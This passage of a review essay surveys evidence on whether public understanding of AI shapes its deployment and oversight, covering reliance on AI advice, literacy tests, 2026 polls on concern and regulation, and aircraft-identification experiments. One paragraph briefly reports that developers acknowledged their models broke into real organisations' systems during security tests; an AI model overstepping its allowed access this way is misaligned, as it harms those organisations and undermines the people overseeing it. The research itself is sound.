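# Does public understanding of AI risk change how AI models are deployed and overseen?

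## How public understanding could affect AI systems, and how one would know

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the industry know about AI systems, what they fear from them and what they want done about them. Governments have begun trying to raise it. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taiwan requires lessons on AI from middle school onward, UNESCO has issued guidance for schools and the United States has an executive order on AI education. Supporters of such programmes often hope that people who understand AI will use it more safely and get companies and governments to make it safer.

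Whether public understanding changes how AI is deployed and overseen depends on how an AI model reaches people. A developer, the company that builds the model, decides what to release. A deployer, such as a hospital, school or app maker, puts it to use. Users then act on its output, while regulators, courts and the companies' own staff oversee the process with varying attention. Public understanding could make a difference at any of these points, or at none if it doesn't change what anyone does.

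### Literacy, worry and political demand

Public understanding of AI can mean AI literacy, risk awareness or political demand. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, what they can and cannot do and where they fail, and being able to use and judge them accordingly. Many definitions draw on a 2020 framework by Long and Magerko, which *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) summarises as the ability to understand how AI works, evaluate it critically and work with it effectively. Risk awareness means knowing about harms from AI and being concerned about them. Political demand means wanting the government to act, and letting that influence one's votes, donations or letters to representatives.

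A programmer who works with AI tools all day might know that chatbots invent citations, and test the code they write for her. She might also think the talk of danger is overblown and choose candidates for their housing policies. She would have high AI literacy, little awareness of AI risk and no political demand for AI oversight. Her father could easily be the reverse, frightened by a news report about cloned voices and willing to sign a petition about it, but unable to explain why a chatbot gets things wrong.

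The three overlap somewhat across a population. In the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, as did people who knew more about AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), however, interest in AI and a habit of looking for information about it shaped people's awareness of European Union rules but did not directly lead to support for them.

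People can support AI regulation without demanding it. Political scientists use "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, as distinct from which side they take. Strongly agreeing with a survey statement about regulating AI takes no effort, and a politician who expects the same voters to vote based on rents and fuel prices can ignore their answers.

### Three routes to an effect

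Public understanding can change AI systems through users, companies or governments. In each case, people have to learn something, believe it and act on it, and then somebody with power over the outcome has to notice and respond.

The route through users has the fewest steps. A person learns that a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently, believes this applies to the answer on her screen, and checks it. If she is using the chatbot on her own, no further step is needed. In a hospital or an office, a supervisor also has to notice that she overrode the system and let the override stand.

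The step from believing to acting is probably the weakest. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviews meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) from health, environmental policy and other fields, and finds that interventions which only add knowledge barely change behaviour. Information about vaccines raised the odds of vaccination by 4%. Education about climate change shifted people's efforts to limit it by 0.09 standard deviations, a very small effect. Knowledge may matter more for checking a chatbot's output than for getting vaccinated, since someone who has never heard that chatbots invent sources has little reason to look one up. In the same review, programmes that had people practise a behaviour and get feedback on it did better than those that only informed them.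 A course in which students look for errors in AI output is therefore more likely to work than a leaflet.

Public understanding could affect AI companies through their customers and critics. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) studied laws that force firms to publish information, such as calorie counts on menus or star ratings for car safety, and described an "action cycle". Consumers must see the information, understand it and let it change what they buy. The firm must then detect the change and respond by reducing the risk. The cycle can break at every step. Customers may not care, or may have no alternative. Lack of choice is a bigger problem with AI, because patients do not choose a hospital's triage software and office workers use whichever chatbot their employer bought. Campaigners can speak for these people but may have different aims. Firms can also respond for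 show, or improve only the figure they have to publish. Weil and colleagues point out that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may take more risks with the rest or discourage high-risk patients.

Their article also reports that when the law required chemical companies to disclose toxic pollution, some of them cut it in anticipation, before the public and the press had responded. This complicates any account of public pressure. An AI developer might likewise hold back a product because its managers expect an outcry, and an observer looking for the outcry would find none.

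The route through voters has the most steps. Voters must form a view on AI, give it enough weight to affect what they do, and vote or campaign accordingly. According to *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* (2026), their representatives must then perceive public preferences correctly and have incentives to act on them that outweigh competing incentives, including their own opinions. They must also be able to act despite tight budgets, legal obstacles and the structure of the political system. If any step fails, public opinion does not affect policy by this route. Policy can also match public opinion without any pressure from voters, if they happened to elect people who already agreed with them.

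Public understanding may have to pass through several steps before it changes how AI systems are deployed or overseen, and the effect can be lost at any of them. If each of five steps had an independent 50% chance of happening, all five would happen one time in 32. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large rise in knowledge could produce a small change in outcomes. The routes also differ in how many people they need. A user who learns to check an AI model's output mostly protects herself and those who depend on her work, so the benefit grows with the number of people who learn. A company or ministry may respond to a few hundred well-placed critics but not to mild worry across a whole country.

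### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Most research on the user route is about how people treat advice from an AI system. The advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

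Appropriate reliance on AI means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting right output. Two well-known tendencies make appropriate reliance harder. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation even when it is known to be more accurate.

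These terms all describe behaviour. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust, which is a state of mind. A tired clerk may distrust a system but follow it anyway to save time. The paper also mentions an older usage in which "misuse" meant overreliance and "disuse" meant underreliance. Misuse more usually means using AI to harm others, or recklessly using it in ways it is not fit for. In this sense, a fraudster who judges every output correctly, and so does not overrely on the system, is still misusing it.

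Overreliance is only part of the problem, because a warning that reduces it can also lead users to reject correct advice, which does less visible damage. Suppose an AI adviser is right on 75 questions out of 100. A user who accepts every answer overrelies 25 times and makes 75 appropriate decisions. A warning then makes her warier of all the answers, so she accepts 15 of the 25 wrong ones and 45 of the 75 right ones. Her overreliance falls by 40 percent, but she also rejects 30 right answers, and her appropriate decisions drop to 55. She accepts 60 percent of both the good and the bad advice, so she is no better at telling them apart.

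*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses a ratio that reveals this, dividing the share of helpful advice that people follow by the share of unhelpful advice that they follow. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as the user in the example does both before and after the warning. In the paper's randomised experiment with 400 people, the measures tested reduced overreliance but mostly reduced useful reliance too. Underreliance can also be the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of their chances to gain from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. The two errors aren't necessarily equally bad. A pharmacist may gladly waste thirty correct warnings to avoid one fatal interaction, and Bo and colleagues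 hold that which error to prioritise depends on the task.

The overall share of appropriate decisions can also mislead. When the AI is usually right, people can raise that share just by accepting more of its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right three times out of four, richer displays raised appropriate reliance from 61.8 to 66.9 percent without helping participants tell correct advice from incorrect. Studies therefore need to report both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

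A person who accepts an AI's advice might have given the same answer without it, so acceptance alone doesn't show reliance. Experimenters therefore often ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, because the other cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

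What teaching can achieve depends partly on how overreliance is defined, which is disputed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by outcome, as in the table, from judging it by strategy. If a doctor defers to a system that outperforms her on a certain kind of scan, and the system is wrong this time, she has overrelied by outcome but not by strategy, because deferring was more likely to give the right answer. General lessons about where AI is strong and weak can plausibly improve strategy, but catching a particular wrong answer usually takes knowledge of the subject, which courses on AI don't provide.

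### Self-ratings and tests

Studies measure AI literacy either by asking people to rate themselves or by setting questions that have right answers. Self-rating was long the dominant method. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a mid-2024 count of 13 self-rating scales and 3 tests, though several new tests have appeared since.

Zhang and colleagues gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan both self-rating items and test questions. For the self-ratings, teachers marked from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". One test question was which of four tasks about a video game suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer is brainstorming new costume designs, because the other tasks, such as listing the characters' abilities, call for accuracy.

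Scores on the questionnaire and the test were only weakly related. Correlations between their parts ran from .07 to .24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Even at .24, one score accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Verí pooled three other studies, with 2,765 German-speaking adults in total, and found a correlation of .055, with a 95 percent interval from −.047 to .156. All three came from one research programme and used one family of questionnaires, so the figure may not carry over to other scales. Poor tests do not seem to explain the weak correlations, since in one of the three studies, scores on a 51-question test correlated .58 with another knowledge test but .04 with self-ratings.

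The simplest reason for the gap is that a self-rating measures what people believe about their skill, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats as distinct from the skill itself. People probably judge themselves by how easily they get a chatbot to do what they want, which does not show them where it fails. Zhang and colleagues identified 43 teachers who rated themselves high and scored low, and 59 who rated themselves low despite near-average scores. Among the 186 teachers with some earlier instruction in AI, 75 rated themselves slightly above average and scored around average or below. No such group stood out among the 102 without instruction. Perhaps a little training raises confidence faster than knowledge, or perhaps confident teachers are more likely to sign up for training.

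Tests also have faults. Zhang and colleagues note that some questions in an existing test require knowing technical terms such as tokenization, but a teacher can use a chatbot sensibly without knowing them. Verí points out that a person may also know a lot about AI and still rely on it poorly. Self-reports are more useful when they cover habits instead of skill. In research Verí describes, people who reported more checking and reflection judged claims more accurately when fact-checking with a chatbot. General self-ratings have a weaker record. Among the pupils in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), they predicted neither how the pupils worked with AI nor how well they did. Asking people after a course whether they feel able to judge AI output measures their confidence. Verí found no validated test of all the skills needed to supervise AI agents, which use tools to carry out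 tasks for a user. Those skills include limiting an agent's access and recovering from its mistakes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show how many people hold an opinion at a given moment and, if pollsters repeat the question, how opinion shifts. They provide little evidence of what people will do. Results also depend on wording. When pollsters leave out a "don't know" option, some respondents with no opinion pick an answer anyway.

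Many studies compare people who know more about AI with people who know less. If the groups behave differently, the cause may be the knowledge, but it may also be schooling or an interest in technology that produced both the knowledge and the behaviour. The behaviour can also produce the knowledge, since careful use of AI teaches people about it. Albarracín and colleagues give an example from personal finance, where financial literacy correlated .29 with sound financial behaviour overall, but only .09 where researchers had measured the behaviour after the literacy. They warn that such correlations can lead policymakers to pick programmes that do not work.

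A randomised trial removes these doubts by assigning a lesson or a warning at random, so that the groups differ only by chance beforehand. Trials provide the best evidence on the user route, but their weakness is the setting. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 recruited novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Trials are less useful for studying companies and voters. Researchers can randomly assign messages about AI risk and measure what people then think or sign, but they cannot randomly assign levels of public alarm to whole countries.

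For laws and company decisions, that leaves case studies, which follow a single decision from beginning to end. Cause is hard to establish in these studies because one accident can alarm the public and the regulator on the same day, and public alarm may have played no part in the law that follows. A case is stronger evidence of public influence if the alarm came before the decision, the decision-makers recorded that it influenced them, and a similar decision that drew no public attention went the other way.

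## What surveys show about public knowledge, concern and support for regulation

Polls are the most common kind of evidence on public understanding of AI. Polls from 2026 consistently find that most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it more, and the few that tested people's knowledge found large gaps. It is much less clear that people who know more about AI are more likely to want more regulation.

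### The main polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%. While 47% wanted American companies to slow AI development, 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Asked to compare two risks, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

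*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on 2,140 adults whom the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed on 24–28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say too quickly. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

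The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked largely the same people the same questions twice, which makes its survey better for tracking change. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults who answered between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 who answered between 16 June and 19 July, including 1,241 who answered both times. Asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 65% chose too little in spring and 68% in summer. Both times, 8% chose too much.

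Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Overall, 59% thought products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said such products made them nervous, so some people held both views. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with the lowest share in the United States (31%) and the highest in Singapore (81%). Americans want more regulation, but most do not trust their government to do it well.

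### How the question shapes the answer

Each of these polls has a margin of error of about three points, which covers chance differences in who was interviewed. It does not cover the effect of how a question is asked, which can be many times larger. The table below shows seven results on regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll by a progressive polling project. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, commissioned by an advocacy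 group that favours stricter rules.

| Poll | What people chose between | Share for more regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing mandatory independent safety standards | 86% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Government is doing enough, or not | 74% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% |
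| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation or less | 66% |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% |
| Stanford HAI, on a 50-state survey of 2025 | Federal regulation will go too far, not far enough, or not sure | 41% |

The last survey looks like an outlier mainly because it let people say they were not sure, and a third of them did. Only 27% thought regulation would go too far. In the Annenberg survey, just 1% had no answer on whether the government had done enough, but in spring a third of the same people were unsure whether federal or state governments should take the lead. Many people who want more regulation probably have little idea what it should include.

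Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, also inflates some figures. People may agree out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86% did. Two similar statements drew 84% and 82% agreement. One of them first asserted that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and then said that Congress should address it, so anyone who disagreed seemed to oppose addressing a serious risk. Six other questions in the same poll described a policy, gave one argument for it and one against, and asked for support or opposition. Support ranged from 55% to 70%. The policies differ, so the gap can't be attributed to agreement bias alone. Measuring the bias would require asking two random halves of a sample about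 the same policy, with each half seeing a different format.

The alternative on offer can matter even more. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which covers the same June poll, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. Some voters who dropped the ban may have chosen neither option, but at least 4% of the sample must have switched from the ban to the regulated data centre. These voters count as opponents of data centres in one question and supporters in the other, without having changed their minds.

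A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's followed the same pattern, winning 63% to 17% against no regulation but losing 21% to 66% against guardrails. This makes two polls on data centres hard to interpret. In the Annenberg summer survey, 61% opposed new data centres in their area, as did 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll. Neither pollster offered safeguards as an option, so nobody can tell how many of these people would oppose data centres even with them.

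Sponsors influence polls mostly through how they word the options. In the option that the AI Policy Institute labelled "no regulation", all responsibility for illegal activity fell on users, while the alternative was guardrails that would stop AI from creating bioweapons. Few people would choose the first. A survey by Ipsos and Google, included in Stanford HAI's report, made innovation the more attractive option. Across the countries covered, 58% thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41% thought it more important to protect industries through regulation. Regulation in that question meant shielding businesses, with no reference to bioweapons. Both results may be accurate about the choice people were given, but neither is enough to show that "the public wants regulation" or "the public wants innovation". The AI Policy Institute did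 at least publish its wording and the result that weakened its own side's case for a ban.

### Change over time

Because wording matters so much, differences between pollsters' figures are weak evidence of change. Three pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News found 59% in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and NORC found 64% in September. The lower September figure does not establish that alarm fell over the summer, because no repeated question shows a decline.

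Polls that repeated the same questions show that worry about AI rose between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. On a similar question about harm and good, Gallup (2026) recorded a rise from 31% to 39%. Gallup's figures are lower because respondents could also answer that AI does equal amounts of both, as 52% did. Its figure had been 40% in 2023, so part of the recent rise reversed an earlier fall. Expectations of job losses have grown more among young adults than among older people. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among those over 65, the figure rose from 58% to 63%.

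Support for regulation changed less, partly because it was already high. The share who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough rose from 69% to 74% over the same eleven months. Between the two Annenberg waves, the share saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so there may have been no change. Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points in those four months. People's opinions apparently shift faster about a building near their homes that affects electricity bills and water than about regulation in general.

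Ipsos has the longest survey series outside the United States. The share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, with ChatGPT released between the two surveys, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. The set of countries surveyed changed over time, so small movements mean little.

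### September 2026 as a before-and-after comparison

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Polls from before and after that month are as close as anything to a natural experiment on how a public warning affects opinion.

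The salience of AI changed most. Navigator Research asks people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then more quickly to 16% in September and 21% in early October. AI gained more over the year than any other issue Navigator listed.

The evidence on worry is mixed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, no higher than in March. That question may be a poor measure of worry, since people can come to fear for humanity's future and still find AI useful day to day. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, did report a rise in worry. After a week of public warnings in Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of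 AI* found that worry had grown there too.

The best repeated question on extinction comes from YouGov, though its baseline dates from April 2023. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll can't be compared directly with that figure, because Quinnipiac asked about systems that could "potentially threaten" survival, which is a weaker idea than the end of the human race. Both questions are also ambiguous, because a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand may say she is very concerned, given how bad the outcome would be. In YouGov's series, concern was not partisan in 2023 but is becoming so. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals,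 while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

These changes cannot be attributed to the resignation alone. Since July, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that their models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, and Quinnipiac introduced its September poll with a reference to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The campaign for the November midterm elections was also under way. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, included a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Public attention had begun rising before September. It grew quickly that month, but the polls cannot separate the effects of the resignation, the security breaches and the election campaign.

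The share of people who ranked AI among their five priorities tripled to 21%, but that only put it level with crime and taxes. Living costs and inflation were on 61% of people's lists, jobs and the economy on 44%, and healthcare on 41%. Three times as many people, 66%, told Navigator that they wanted more regulation. The smaller number is the better guide to how much ignoring AI would hurt a politician, though it can change suddenly. In a discussion in the online magazine The Argument, its director of political data recalled that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, had always polled badly. The polls did not show how much ending it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened.

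### What people know

Most polls ask people how much they know about AI, but few test them. A Rutgers survey of 5,154 people did both. Respondents judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and their average score was 48%, when guessing would average 50%. Yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said so, but their average score was only 49%. This fits the weak link between self-ratings and tests that Zhang and colleagues found among teachers, and it suggests that daily use teaches people very little about how AI works. Rutgers recruited through a commercial online panel, without random selection, so the sample may differ from the population in ways that weighting does not fix.

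Most US adults know that chatbots make things up, which is the fact that matters most for overreliance. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About three quarters agreed that an AI system's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 68% rejected the claim that a system with an internet connection never makes things up. Fewer people understood when and why errors happen. Only 51% rejected the idea that AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written, while 18% accepted it and 31% took neither side. Users who believe this have a reason not to check answers when they trust their prompts. Agreement bias may explain part of the difference, since the best-known fact was one where the right response was to agree.

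People also overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated video. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real recording from a fake, and 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. In the youngest group, born between 1997 and 2008, the figures were 76% and 38%. Young people probably share more videos of every kind, and the sharing figures exclude anyone who never found out.

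### Whether knowledge goes with demand for rules

If understanding AI made people want it regulated, support for regulation should rise with knowledge. Many pollsters use how often people use AI as a proxy for knowledge, comparing daily users, occasional users and people who never use it. These groups differ much more in their feelings about AI than in their support for regulation. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, against 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. But 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate it. The sample included only 253 non-users, so the eight-point gap between them and heavy users could be due to chance.

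Navigator's October poll shows a similar pattern. Frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, by 40% to 26%, while people who rarely or never used it were far more anxious than hopeful, by 58% to 11%. But 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation, compared with 66% overall, so support for regulation is not limited to people who dislike AI.

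Heavy users of AI were more worried than non-users in some earlier polling. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By March 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked about AI's effects on society, people who had never used AI were the more pessimistic group. The two surveys asked different questions, and the users had also changed. In early 2023, a frequent user was likely to be an enthusiast who followed the arguments about AI. By 2026, Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and that almost a third of workers needed AI for their jobs.

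In Quinnipiac's March poll, the share of people who were very concerned about AI rose with how much they said they knew about it, from 31% of those who knew hardly anything to 50% of those who knew a great deal. But when people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, the figure for the most knowledgeable group is 79%, slightly below the 83% in the two middle groups. The most knowledgeable group was also no more likely than the others to expect AI to do more harm than good. The groups differed most clearly in whether they had an opinion at all. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 69% of those who knew hardly anything couldn't say, compared with 27% of those who claimed to know a great deal.

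In a 50-state survey from 2025, 46% of college graduates thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high-school education or less. About a quarter of each group thought it would go too far. Most of the difference came from the undecided, who made up 28% of graduates and 38% of the less educated group. If knowledge of AI follows the same pattern, teaching people about it would lead some of the undecided to support regulation but would change few opponents' minds. However, graduates also tend to differ in income, age and interest in politics, any of which could explain these results.

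None of these measures tests AI literacy, though the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also linked knowledge to support for regulation. Daily users scored no better than everyone else on the Rutgers test, so polls that ask the same people factual and policy questions, and report support for rules by score, would be far more informative than another count of daily users.

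AI experts know more about AI than the public and are much more optimistic about it. In 2024 Pew surveys summarised by Stanford HAI, 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of American adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Pew defined experts as authors and presenters at AI conferences. These people chose the field and earn their living from it, so their views may owe as much to their careers as to their knowledge. Still, their optimism is hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry about AI only once they understand it.

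## Whether people who know more about AI rely on it better

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public, but that does not show they use it better. Several studies have compared people who already know more about AI with people who know less, looking at how they treat its advice, how well they judge the work they do with it and how willing they are to use it. None of these studies taught participants about AI, so the differences they found may have causes other than knowledge.

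### A curve between knowledge and reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. The aircraft differed in features such as the shape of the tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

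In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it was wrong about half the time regardless of how the researchers described its source. The main outcome was how often people changed their answer after seeing advice, which they did in 23% of rounds.

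Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions made up a fifth of the score. One asked which types of AI exist, and the right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which are three ways of training a model. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or in the news, made up two fifths. Experience with programming and with applications that the person recognised as AI made up the other two fifths. The quiz added little to most scores because only 25 of 9,016 people got both questions fully right. A high score therefore mostly reflected contact with AI, and the average was only 0.23.

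People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know least, automation bias among people who know a little, and more balanced reliance among people who know a lot. They compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. Someone who has just started to learn about AI may feel she understands it before she knows where it fails.

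The rising part of the curve is better supported than the falling part. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a formula in which the log-odds of changing an answer (a way of expressing a probability that suits this kind of analysis) depend on the background score, B, along with other factors:

log-odds = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

This curve peaks where B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the decline depends on a small minority. The 16% figure seems to be the formula's result for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest score anyone got, about 0.9, the formula gives roughly 19%, almost the same as for the lowest score. In the averages before adjustment for other factors, the peak comes at a much lower score, near the average.

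Half of the advice was right, so switching less often does not by itself mean less overreliance. The best evidence that people with more background in AI judged advice better is a separate analysis of the switches that either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

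### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets averaged 0.41 for AI background, against 0.25 for the public, on a revised scale that gave the quiz a third of the weight. Fourteen percent of the cadets got both quiz questions right.

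The cadets overrelied on AI less than the public did. Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

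Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice almost as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds against 45.1%. These figures are probably weak evidence on whether whatever protected cadets from bad advice also helped them accept good advice. Only about half of the rounds had right advice, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting it about 90% of the time it was given. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The figures therefore probably include many rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

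Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped the cadets, since West Point teaches all of them about AI and about making decisions under pressure, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its cadets, who have chosen a career in which misidentifying an aircraft can kill people. Military culture may also make them reluctant to abandon a decision, which would reduce overreliance even if they knew nothing about AI. Cadets also changed their answers less than the public did when the adviser was human, which is hard to attribute to knowledge of AI.

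The groups differed in other ways too. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Most cadets were men, and most of the comparison group were women. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets answered two and a half years after its release. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The task doesn't require it, but people's willingness to follow an AI could easily have changed in that time.

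Knowledge of AI does not account for the difference in these data. In the regression, being a cadet was associated with fewer errors, but the estimated effect of AI background was close to zero and smaller than its standard error. The regression tested only for a linear effect, so it could have missed a curved one. The earlier curve doesn't clearly explain the result either. With the original weights, the cadets' average score would be about 0.39, close to the peak of the fitted formula, where it predicts that people change their answers most. But the cadets changed theirs in only 14% of rounds, compared with 23% for the public.

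The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it was extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser makes sense when the testing is real, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the same habit could lead officers to trust a supplier's exaggerated claims.

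### Self-rated literacy and overconfidence

Reliance on AI also depends on how well people judge their results, because those who think the work they did with AI is correct have little reason to check it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT helped, since an earlier group averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, but it scored slightly better alone, at 13.7.

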